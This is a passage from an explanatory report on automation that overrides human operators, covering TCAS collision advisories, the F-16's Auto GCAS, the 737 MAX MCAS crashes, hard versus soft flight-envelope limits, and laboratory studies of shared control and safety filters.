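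Automating the response to an advisory removes the delay and the argument in the cockpit. It would have started the Tupolev climbing while the controller was still unaware of the advisory. It would also follow unnecessary advisories as promptly, so the case for it depends partly on how much harm they do.

### Unnecessary alarms

Many advisories concern aircraft that were never going to collide. In Michalski and Drozdowski's data, 65% of advisories were instructions to level off. Typically, one aircraft is climbing fast towards 35,000 feet while another flies level at 36,000. The climbing aircraft's pilots know they are about to level off, but TCAS calculates only that the two aircraft are closing quickly. Delaying the response until they reach their assigned altitude usually does no harm, so pilots may learn to treat the alarm as optional.

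Olszta and Olson analysed 36,689 advisories from five busy areas around US airports to see how often normal, safe vertical spacing sets off the alarm. Their work was a first step towards reducing such alerts. Airbus offers a function that reduces them by slowing an aircraft's climb or descent earlier as it approaches its assigned altitude.

Obeying an unnecessary advisory usually does little harm. The normal response changes the force on passengers by about a quarter of their weight, and the aircraft may end up a few hundred feet from its assigned altitude or have to abandon a landing. It could also move towards a third aircraft, but Michalski and Drozdowski found no encounter in their data that involved more than two. An occasional unnecessary climb is worth accepting to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision.

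### When the advisory should not win

Some warnings take priority over a TCAS advisory. TCAS uses the aircraft's height above the ground to suppress advisories at low altitude, but it does not plan a path around mountains. If the ground-proximity alarm sounds during an advisory, pilots must obey the alarm first, and the Tupolev's manual already required this in 2002. A stall warning also comes first, because an aircraft that stalls cannot complete the climb. OPSGROUP, a network for people who run flights, notes that crews also disregard climb advisories because they worry about performance when the aircraft is heavy and near its maximum altitude, though that worry is weaker evidence than an actual stall warning.

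The argument from coordination is also weaker when the other aircraft has no working TCAS. Michalski and Drozdowski found that in two weeks of European airline traffic, about 1.4% of flights had the system off, broken or missing, and another 0.6% had it in a mode that announces traffic but doesn't tell the crew how to avoid it. A crew can still avoid one of these aircraft by following its own advisory, but the other crew receives none and may turn or descend without warning.

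The hardest case is the one at Überlingen, where the other crew does the opposite of its advisory. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse an advisory, but its test for doing so did not detect two aircraft descending at almost the same altitude. Engineers had developed a correction before the accident. When Eurocontrol simulated the collision with this correction, TCAS reversed the advisories in time, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's pilots had obeyed the new instruction to climb.

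The TCAS version that Europe now requires includes a correction of this kind. It protects a crew that follows its advisory when the other crew does not, but the crew that complied must then reverse its climb or descent within seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski's data include only five cases in which the second advisory was a reversal. After eight seconds, pilots had followed two correctly and responded too strongly to one. In the other two, they had responded too weakly or gone the wrong way.

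## Aircraft that overrule the pilot: the F-16 and the 737 MAX

TCAS tells pilots what to do but, on most aircraft, leaves the flying to them. The F-16 fighter and Boeing's 737 MAX airliner have systems that move the flight controls themselves. The F-16's system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and its maker credits it with saving 13 pilots. The 737 MAX's system repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings, and 346 people died in two crashes.

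### Why a warning was not enough

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. In a hard turn, blood drains from the brain and the pilot can pass out. At night or in cloud, a pilot can lose track of which way is up. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, blamed the systems' poor results mainly on unnecessary warnings, which pilots quickly learned to ignore. Warnings also can't help an unconscious pilot, and research cited in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) puts the total period of incapacity after a blackout at 28 seconds.

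A jet can hit the ground much sooner than that. In April 2018 a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, passed out while pulling more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity) in a descending half-loop. He made no deliberate control inputs for about five seconds and began to respond only about one second before impact, according to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash. The board listed only physiological causes, so the case is evidence about the limits of pilots rather than about how well automatic recovery works.

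The Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to fly the recovery itself. Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery* that the system worked on a test aircraft by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the accident study and found that it lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. His corrected figures helped revive the project, and the system entered service in 2014.

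People probably died because of the delay. The Air Force lost 34 F-16s and 24 people in crashes of this type between 1992 and 2004 (Fabara, 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*). Auto GCAS would not have prevented all of these crashes, since it needed digital maps and flight computers that many of the jets lacked.

### How the F-16 calculates when to pull up

Auto GCAS continuously predicts what would happen if it started a recovery now. According to *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009), the calculation starts with the aircraft's position, speed and attitude. It also accounts for the aircraft's weight, the stores it is carrying and the thrust available.

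Next, it scans a stored map of elevation points. The scanned area can be a narrow fan ahead of the jet, a wider fan or a circle, and the software divides it into bands by distance. It keeps only the highest point in each band, which turns a three-dimensional landscape into a simple side view. This method is cautious because it treats a peak slightly to one side as if it were straight ahead.

The software then predicts the recovery path, which consists of a short delay before the aircraft responds, a manoeuvre in which the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, and the climb away. It then adds margins for errors in the map, the navigation and the prediction, and compares the path with the side view of the terrain. If the two touch and the system's checks on its own data find no fault, the autopilot takes over. It returns control to the pilot once the jet is clear.

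A fixed minimum height would not do the same job, as a rough calculation shows. If an F-16 is flying at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) and needs one second to roll upright, in a 30-degree dive it loses 100 metres during the roll and about 135 more during a 5-g pull, for a total of about 235 metres. In a 60-degree dive, it loses about 650 metres. A trigger set at 400 metres would interrupt the 30-degree dive needlessly and act too late in the 60-degree dive.

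### Doing no harm comes before preventing the crash

The designers required Auto GCAS, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to prevent collisions. According to Shapiro, doing no harm means that the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the airframe or the pilot, or endanger either. It therefore must not intervene when the data look unreliable, even though it will then fail to prevent some crashes.

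To meet the second requirement, engineers need to measure how early is too early for an automatic recovery. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) describe one method in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Engineers used the results to find the point at which pilots would no longer regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment at which a recovery could clear the ground.

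Auto GCAS makes few false overrides because it acts late. Alert pilots will already have pulled up, so most of those still diving need help. The forklift supervisor, by contrast, watched decisions that were almost all correct. Suppose that in 10,000 low passes, 9,999 pilots are alert and one is not. A system that interrupts 1% of the alert pilots produces about 100 false overrides for every justified one. If acting later means it interrupts only one in 100,000 alert pilots, it produces about one false override for every ten justified ones.

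Pulling up later leaves a smaller margin for error. In the 60-degree dive above, the jet drops another 173 metres if the pull-up starts one second later. In flight tests, crews began with a margin of at least four seconds before a recovery would be too late, then reduced it to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reported that on one test flight the jet flew so low that an engineer on the programme could see dirt coming off the desert floor, yet there were no unwanted activations. According to Shapiro, the laboratory's tests covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure.

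Fabara writes that the pilot can cancel a recovery at any time or switch the system off. A separate function lets a disoriented pilot start an automatic recovery. Arrows on the head-up display, which projects flight data in front of the pilot, move toward each other as a pull-up approaches. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who found the arrows useful for predicting what the jet would do. The researchers also warned that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before, trusting the system to save them.

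### Thirteen pilots, and how anyone knows

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground-collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli arm gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The Air Force had expected it to save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, so it has already saved more people than forecast.

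Counting an event as a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. Shapiro describes a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when it rolled upright and climbed. The instructor, watching from another F-16, could not tell whether the student or the software had recovered the jet. They worked it out afterwards from the head-up display recording. Lockheed Martin's account of a rescue in Arizona, which appears to be the same one, adds that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder.

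This was clearly a save, because the pilot was unconscious and had only seconds left. It can be less certain that the system saved a pilot who was conscious but distracted, since that pilot might have looked up and recovered alone. But a few doubtful cases would not change the overall conclusion, and each save matters far more than an unneeded climb.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the other well-known figure, that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Lyons and colleagues write more cautiously that the engineers designed it to prevent up to 98% of past accidents. The figure is therefore mainly a design estimate, and the service record is too short to confirm it. Even if the system had saved all 12 aircraft in 12 attempts, a true success rate of 78% would produce that record about one time in 20. The tallies of saves also leave out needless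 pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent even though it was working.

### Crashes it did not prevent

Auto GCAS cannot prevent every crash. It cannot move the throttle (The Aviationist, *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot*, 2016), so it may be unable to recover a jet that needs less power. It also does not account for other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory has tested a version that does, but as of the laboratory's 2020 account, the jets lacked a suitable radio link for sharing their positions.

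In other cases Auto GCAS was fitted but unavailable. On 23 March 2022 an F-16 pilot over Louisiana was flying low and slowly to inspect a light aircraft. He meant to retract the flaps but moved a similar switch beside the flap switch, which put the flight controls into a backup mode. The flaps retracted anyway and the jet shuddered, which is normal in that mode. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, he wrongly concluded that he had lost control, and he ejected four seconds after moving the switch. The crash destroyed the aircraft, worth about $27 million. Auto GCAS could not act because it does not operate with the flap switch in the extended position. The pilot's error combined a slip with a misjudgment of the aircraft's state, and automatic recovery might not have stopped him from ejecting.

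A fault can also disable the pilot's instruments and the automatic protection together. An F-16 in South Korea suffered a partial power failure 11 seconds after take-off. In under 30 seconds it lost several systems, including Auto GCAS and the navigation system that displays the horizon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

A Taiwanese crash in January 2026, before Taiwan had installed Auto GCAS, raises the same difficulty. A young captain whose navigation system had failed followed another jet by eye, lost it in cloud, became disoriented and crashed into the sea. Disorientation is one of the main dangers Auto GCAS addresses, but Focus Taiwan's *Control Yuan orders Air Force to make changes after fatal F-16V crash* reports that, according to investigators, the technology would not have directly addressed a navigation failure. They still urged the air force to install it sooner. That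 seems right, because most pilots who become disoriented are flying jets whose navigation works.

### What MCAS was for

Boeing added an automatic control to the 737 MAX for a different reason. The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward. When the nose is high relative to the oncoming air, the engines produce extra lift, which makes the control column feel lighter than the rules allow as the aircraft nears a stall. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by pushing the nose down. Boeing treated it as a way to make the MAX handle like its predecessor, so that airlines would need little retraining, not as a way to overrule pilots.

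MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the column. They trim it with a thumb switch that runs an electric motor, or by turning a wheel beside the seat.

MCAS acted only when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off, and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX has one of these sensors on each side of its nose, but the original MCAS used only one of them on any flight. MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The pilot could interrupt it by pressing the thumb switch, but it started again if the sensor reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

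Boeing first planned to limit MCAS to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees, but raised the limit when it extended the system to lower speeds, Dominic Gates reported in the *Seattle Times* in March 2019. The higher limit applied to each activation separately. The stabiliser could move a little under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could use up nearly all of that range.

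### Lion Air Flight 610

On 28 October 2018 mechanics in Bali fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a second-hand angle sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On its next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim and flew to Jakarta adjusting the trim with the hand wheel. The captain later reported some of the faults but left out the most useful facts, that a stall warning had sounded throughout and that he had disconnected the trim.

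The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain's column began to shake, a warning of an imminent stall, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Once they raised the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain corrected it with his thumb switch more than 20 times while the first officer searched for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. The captain then handed control to the first officer. The first officer's corrections were shorter, and the stabiliser moved further towards nose-down each time. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

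The captain had been keeping the aircraft in the air with corrections, probably without understanding what they were for. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, apart from an entry in a list of abbreviations, and out of the training for pilots moving from older 737s. So he could not warn the first officer that the nose would go down again five seconds after each correction.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

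Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin describing the symptoms of a false sensor reading. Crews were to respond with the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. The bulletin did not mention MCAS, though Boeing named it in a message a few days later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the procedure mandatory and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In an analysis that December, the agency estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

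On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. It read about 75 degrees while the right one read 15, and the captain's control column began to shake. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report gives the stabiliser's position after the crew raised the flaps and the autopilot disconnected. A lower number means more nose-down trim.

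| Event | Stabiliser before | Stabiliser after |
|---|---|---|
| First MCAS activation | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Crew's correction | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Second MCAS activation | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Crew's correction | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Crew uses the cutout switches, and MCAS sends a third command | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Crew briefly uses electric trim again, over two minutes later | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Last MCAS activation | 2.3 | 1.0 |

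The cutout switches stopped the third command from moving the stabiliser. But the stabiliser stayed about half-way between where it had started and its lowest point, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard on the column. The switches also disconnected the thumb switch, which was the quickest way to correct the trim. Earlier 737s had separate cutout switches for automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim, but on the MAX either switch turned off both.

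That left the hand wheel, but the first officer tried it and reported that it was not working. Pulling the column back to hold the nose up put a heavy load on the stabiliser, and the wheel had to turn against that load. The load grows with the square of speed, so it roughly doubles between 250 and 350 knots. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft passed its 340-knot limit. Pilots of early 737s learned to let the nose drop to ease the load, turn the wheel quickly, and repeat. The Ethiopian crew was too close to the ground to try this safely.

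The crew apparently reconnected the electric trim, which also gave MCAS control of the stabiliser. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into a field six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

Investigators disagreed about how much the crew contributed. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart accepted that MCAS was central, but objected that the report said too little about the crew's failure to reduce power and to trim the aircraft fully before using the cutout switches. Both points have merit. Boeing's bulletin said that crews could use electric trim first, and less power would have made the hand wheel easier to turn. But the crew had to do this while the column was shaking, alarms were sounding and the aircraft was diving.

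### The four-second assumption

Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise and counter a false MCAS activation within about four seconds. In that time, MCAS moved the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot could correct fairly easily, but within ten seconds it moved the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees. The US House transportation committee disclosed in a 2020 report that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic".

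The tests behind the assumption were also too easy. The NTSB found in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the other effects of a failed angle sensor, so the test pilots did not face the shaking column or the airspeed and altitude warnings. The existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser also matched the symptoms poorly. A runaway stabiliser typically keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilot used the thumb switch and then started again. A pilot could naturally have thought that the correction had fixed the problem.

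Boeing, like Uber, relied on people to respond to an emergency. Uber's operator was distracted and received no alert. The 737 MAX pilots were paying attention, but they had too many warnings to deal with, and none of the warnings identified the cause.

### The redesign

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares both angle sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. In the two accidents, the readings differed by about 21 and 59 degrees, so this change alone would have prevented the false activations. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it never moves the stabiliser too far for pilots to hold the nose up by pulling the column. Boeing added a working alert for sensor disagreement to every aircraft, airlines had to give pilots simulator training, and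 the manuals now describe MCAS.

Switching MCAS off when the sensors disagree has little downside. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which tested the MAX separately, found it stable without MCAS. Using one sensor therefore exposed every flight to the risk of a dangerous failure to improve how the controls feel in a situation airline crews rarely meet.

### Comparing the two overrides

Auto GCAS on the F-16 overrides the pilot more forcefully than MCAS on the 737 MAX, since it can roll an inverted jet upright and pull 5 g. The force of an override is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

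| | Auto GCAS | MCAS in 2018 | MCAS since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for acting | Navigation data, stored terrain and a predicted path | One angle sensor | Two angle sensors |
| Response to suspect data | Does not act | Acted anyway | Switches off for the flight |
| Duration | Until the jet is clear of the ground | Up to about 9 seconds each time | One limited movement |
| Force | Roll to upright and 5-g pull | 2.5 degrees of stabiliser, which could accumulate | Less than the pilot can counter with the column |
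| Repetition | Only if another collision is imminent | Again and again while the reading stayed high | Once per event |
| Pilot's way to win | Cancel at any time | Thumb switch briefly, or cutout switches at the cost of electric trim | Pull the column, or use the same switches |

How the software handles conflicting data matters more than how many sensors the aircraft has. The MAX had a second angle sensor that was working on both flights, but MCAS did not use it. The F-16's software checks its data before acting, and when it does not act, the pilot is no worse off than before the system entered service in 2014.

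The share of activations that are false also depends on how often the real danger occurs. Airline pilots very rarely fly by hand with the flaps up and the nose dangerously high. Suppose this happens once in 10 million flights, and an angle sensor gives a falsely high reading once in a million flights. A system that relies on one sensor would then activate wrongly about ten times for every time it activated as intended. These figures are invented, but false readings caused the activations on all three of the flights described here.

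A pilot's ability to override the automation depends as much on time and knowledge as on switches. An F-16 pilot who cancels a recovery knows what is pulling the nose up and keeps normal control afterwards. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the electric trim from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this feature for MCAS because a pilot pulling the nose too high would otherwise have switched MCAS off just when it was needed. A Lion Air pilot who pulled back was therefore using a method that stopped nose-down trim on earlier 737s but could not stop MCAS.

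### Hard limits and soft limits

Aircraft makers have long disagreed about whether pilots should be able to override limits on how sharply an airliner may turn, climb or pull up. Modern Airbus aircraft have hard limits. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g or raising the nose far enough to stall. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits. The controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it. Robotics researchers who design safety filters face the same choice between hard and soft limits.

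Hard limits let a frightened pilot react immediately. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back and get close to the steepest safe climb without judging where the stall begins. A pilot with soft limits has to find that point by feel, and may pull too little for fear of stalling or too much in panic. Hard limits also help when the pilot is wrong about what the aircraft is doing, because a disoriented pilot can confidently override a soft limit.

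Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific after an engine lost power. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the Airbus limit, and bent the wings, but everyone survived. With a 2.5-g limit, the pull-out would have taken longer and used more height. However, a hard limit on bank might have stopped the aircraft from rolling into the dive, so the accident can also be used to argue for hard limits.

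The landing on the Hudson River in January 2009 also shows both a benefit and a drawback of software that overrules the pilot. After birds disabled both engines of a US Airways Airbus A320, the captain flew it slowly onto the water while software protected it from a stall. The NTSB found that the same software reduced the effect of his last attempts to raise the nose, so the aircraft hit the water harder than it might have, though everyone survived. Without the software, a pilot might have landed more gently or might have stalled at 100 feet.

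A hard limit is most dangerous when its data are wrong. In November 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at the same reading as it climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, because it disagreed with the other two. They then pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not fully overrule them with the stick. At one point the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The crew stopped the descent after losing about 4,000 feet, spoke to the airline's technicians, and restored normal control by switching off some of the computers that supplied the false data. They had time to do this at 31,000 feet, but might not have had time just after take-off.

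Removing the limits when the data become unreliable avoids this problem but gives the pilot a harder job with little warning. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the stall protection switched off. One of the pilots kept pulling the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. He may have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which is normally true.

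A simple comparison of crash rates cannot settle the dispute, because fatal crashes are rare and Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in many other ways. The better choice probably depends on whether the pilot or the data is more likely to be wrong in a given emergency. Hard limits make most sense where the pilot can quickly switch them off and where the data come from several sensors that fail in different ways, unlike three identical sensors exposed to the same ice.

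Auto GCAS is a soft limit because the pilot can always cancel it. This adds almost no risk when the pilot is unconscious, since nobody is resisting the recovery. A disoriented pilot, though, may believe an upside-down jet is upright, mistake the recovery for a malfunction, and cancel it. A hard limit would save that pilot, but if an error in the system's map caused a false pull-up into the path of another aircraft, the pilot would have no way to stop it.

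## Experiments: correcting the operator's command or the operator's picture

Researchers can rarely tell from an accident report how the same people would have performed if authority had been divided differently. In a laboratory, they can give people the same task under several arrangements and compare the results. Most of these experiments alter the operator's command before it reaches the machine. Others change only what the operator sees or feels, in the hope that a better-informed operator will give better commands.

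### Averaging two safe commands

Engineers often write the weighted average used in blending in terms of α, the machine's share of authority:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_robot

Here u is the command the machine carries out.

Suppose a car is heading straight for a parked lorry and must steer at least 6 degrees to either side to avoid it. The driver steers 10 degrees left and the software steers 10 degrees right. Either command alone would avoid the lorry, but if α, the software's share of the authority, is one half, they cancel out and the car hits it. Counting left as negative, the blended angle is −10 + 20α degrees, which is less than 6 degrees from straight ahead whenever α is between 0.2 and 0.8. The car avoids the lorry only if either the driver or the software has at least 80% of the authority.

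A gradual handover does not solve this, because α has to pass through the dangerous range on its way from 0 to 1. If α rises steadily over one second, a car travelling at 30 mph steers at the lorry for 0.6 seconds and covers about 8 metres in that time.

The set of safe commands is not convex, so a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. Better information would not help here, since the driver and the software both know where the lorry is.

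In *Diffusion-SAFE*, Fan and Kennedy (2025) compared several ways of handing control from a human driver to software on simulated race tracks with obstacles. The software took over when it predicted trouble. One method, simple blending, reduced the driver's share of control step by step. Their own method blends whole plans instead of single commands. It predicts the driver's next few seconds of steering and speed, adds random noise to that plan, and cleans up the result with a model trained on good driving. The more noise it adds, the further the plan moves from the driver's, until it becomes the software's own. Because the model learned from complete manoeuvres, its plans tend to pass an obstacle on one side or the other. During the clean-up, the software also uses a map to push the plan away from obstacles and track edges.

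| Handover method | Car stayed safe | Left the track | Hit an obstacle | Abruptness of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple blending | 76% | 8% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Sudden switch to the software | 89% | 5% | 6% | 0.52 |
| Blending plans, without the push from the map | 84% | 6% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Blending plans, with the push | 93% | 3% | 4% | 0.08 |

A sudden switch was jerky but much safer than simple blending, which suggests that the period of mixed control did much of the harm.

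### Assistance towards a guessed goal

To help someone steer a robot arm to an object, the software has to work out which object they want. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, inferred this from the joystick. They assumed that people move roughly efficiently towards what they want, so a movement is more probable under a goal that it brings closer. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each goal:

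P(goal | movements) ∝ P(movements | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a cup, a block and a canteen each start with a probability of one third, and every push of the joystick is twice as likely from someone who wants the cup as from someone who wants the block or the canteen. The cup's probability rises to 50% after one push, 67% after two and 80% after three.

Earlier systems waited until one goal was probable enough, then helped the operator reach it. The newer system helps from the start by choosing the movement with the lowest average remaining cost across all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. If three pieces of food lie on a plate, it can turn the fork downwards and move it towards the plate before it has identified which piece the person wants.

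The software infers the operator's goal only from joystick movements, not from where the arm goes. Otherwise the arm would drift towards the most likely goal, and the software would treat the drift it had caused as proof that it had guessed correctly.

Javdani and colleagues tested this with 22 people who used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. Each person tried direct control, the older wait-and-blend method, the new method and full autonomy, five times each. The older method's confidence was high enough for it to assist only 31% of the time, and it was no faster than direct control. The new method was faster than both, required less joystick movement and speared the intended bite more often. Full autonomy was fastest, but it chose the bite, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

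People felt less in control as the software did more. In a simpler test, ten people with robotics experience picked up objects faster with the new method but tended to prefer the older one. The group was too small to establish that preference.

The feeding study also exposed a weakness that matters more for safety. The camera's estimate of where the food was was sometimes slightly off. Some people tried to correct the fork's position, but the arm kept moving back to the wrong place against their input. Javdani and colleagues mention this in their discussion but don't say how often it happened. They suggest detecting such conflicts and reducing the assistance.

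The arm behaved this way because the software treated the goal as uncertain but the positions of objects as known. If someone keeps pushing the fork a centimetre to the left, the software's estimate of which bite they want can become less certain, but it cannot infer that the bite is a centimetre further left than the camera indicates.

Goal inference, like other corrections to joystick input, does little for an operator who is wrong about the situation. If someone mistakes the salt for the sugar, the software will infer that they want the salt and help them reach it. Formal models of obedience address the harder problem of inferring a person's values from their orders.

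People may not report such mistakes either. In the feeding study, 19 participants failed at least once under direct control, but only two commented on their own performance. Others blamed the joystick, the viewpoint or the system. Developers who rely on users' comments to find operator errors would therefore miss many.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter needs a definition of failure, such as hitting someone, and a way to predict whether the machine can still avoid it. It can work without information about what the operator wants.

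The safe set contains every state from which some sequence of actions would avoid failure indefinitely. A forklift that is travelling at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. If a worker is 80 centimetres ahead, the forklift is outside the safe set even though it has not yet hit anyone.

If the operator's command would take the machine out of the safe set, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the machine inside. For the forklift, the filter limits the speed so that the stopping distance never exceeds the gap. Ignoring delays, the limit is 2 metres per second with a gap of 1 metre, 1.6 with a gap of 64 centimetres, and 1 with a gap of 25 centimetres. The forklift will slow to a stop even if the operator holds the joystick fully forward.

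For a racing car, no simple formula gives the answer. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, trained neural networks to estimate it through more than three weeks of simulated driving, much of which deliberately put the car in danger. One quantity, V(x), is the smallest clearance that a car in state x would have from now on if it did everything possible to stay safe. Clearance means the distance to the edge of the track or the nearest car, whichever is smaller. Another, Q(x, u), is the same quantity if the car first carries out command u. The filter chooses the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

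Q(x, u) ≥ γ·V(x)

The researchers set γ to 0.7, so one command can use up at most 30% of the remaining clearance. If V is 2 metres, it can fall to no less than 1.4 after one step and 0.98 after the next, and it never falls below zero if the estimates are right. The filter runs 30 times a second, so it allows a quick approach to the limit but slows the last part of that approach.

A conventional "last-resort" filter does not intervene until V reaches zero, then takes full control from the driver. The F-16's Auto GCAS works broadly this way. The drawback is that such a late intervention is sudden.

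Oh and colleagues' filter tests 2,000 commands along the line between the driver's command and that of an emergency policy, which is designed to keep the car as safe as possible. It searches only this line because the networks' estimates were not accurate enough to search all possible commands safely. The method is a form of blending in which the software picks the smallest α that passes the safety check. In the lorry example, it would leave the driver's 10-degree swerve unchanged. If the driver kept going straight and the emergency policy steered 10 degrees right, the filter would choose 6 degrees right.

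Because the filter searches along only one line, it can miss a smaller correction. If the driver steered 5 degrees left, one more degree left would be enough, but every other command on the line to the emergency policy's command is further right. The filter would steer the car 6 degrees right, against the driver's choice of direction. This should be rare, because the emergency policy would probably steer towards the side the car was already heading for.

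### Eighty-three drivers at Silverstone

Oh and colleagues tested the filter on 83 people in a realistic racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The typical participant could drive but had never raced. Participants drove a BMW racing car around the Silverstone circuit, with a slower Mazda to overtake. The researchers divided them into three groups with similar experience: 29 had the new filter, 29 had a last-resort filter and 25 had no assistance.

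Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their assigned condition and five more without help. Before the middle session, all participants heard only that they might receive assistance, so that believing they had help would affect every group. When a filter intervened, arrows on the screen showed how it had changed the steering, throttle or brakes.

The new filter kept failures (leaving the track or hitting the other car) close to zero, and drivers using it had significantly fewer failures per minute than drivers without assistance. The improvement came mainly from staying on the track, as collisions fell but not significantly. The researchers suggest that unassisted drivers often overtook too fast and left the track, which left less chance for a collision. The two filters did not differ significantly on either kind of failure.

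The two filters differed more in how they affected the driver. The new filter changed commands for more of the session (30.3%, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter), but its changes were smaller. They averaged 0.184, compared with 0.305, on a scale where swinging the wheel from full left to full right counts as 2. People with the new filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control than those with the last-resort filter, and were more satisfied than either of the other groups. Their sense of control was not significantly lower than that of people with no filter.

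This is good for comfort, and a driver who finds a filter tolerable is less likely to switch it off. But people whose commands the software altered almost a third of the time felt about as much in control as people who really were, so they might overestimate their own skill. When the assistance ended, lap times got slightly worse in both filter groups, while the unassisted group kept improving. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits Bainbridge's warning about losing skill, and ten minutes is a short time for such an effect to appear.

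The study shows that a filter can protect a car from an inexperienced driver when the software has almost perfect information about the situation. The simulator supplied the distances to the track edge and the other car directly, so there were no errors from a dirty camera or a missed obstacle. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when the driver sees the situation correctly but the software's information is wrong.

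### Taking over too late

Diffusion-SAFE's takeovers failed in 7% of cases in simulation and 13% with a real car. The car was a small laboratory vehicle on tracks marked with tape, so the 13% figure is weak evidence of how often takeovers would fail on ordinary roads.

In simulation, the software failed mainly because it intervened too late. It sampled 15 predictions of what the driver would do over the next three seconds and took over when more than half of them left the safe area. On tracks with sudden sharp bends, this happened only when it was too late to save the car. In other failures, the software began with too little authority to correct a plan that was already far off the track. With the laboratory car, delays of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in measuring its position made late intervention worse.

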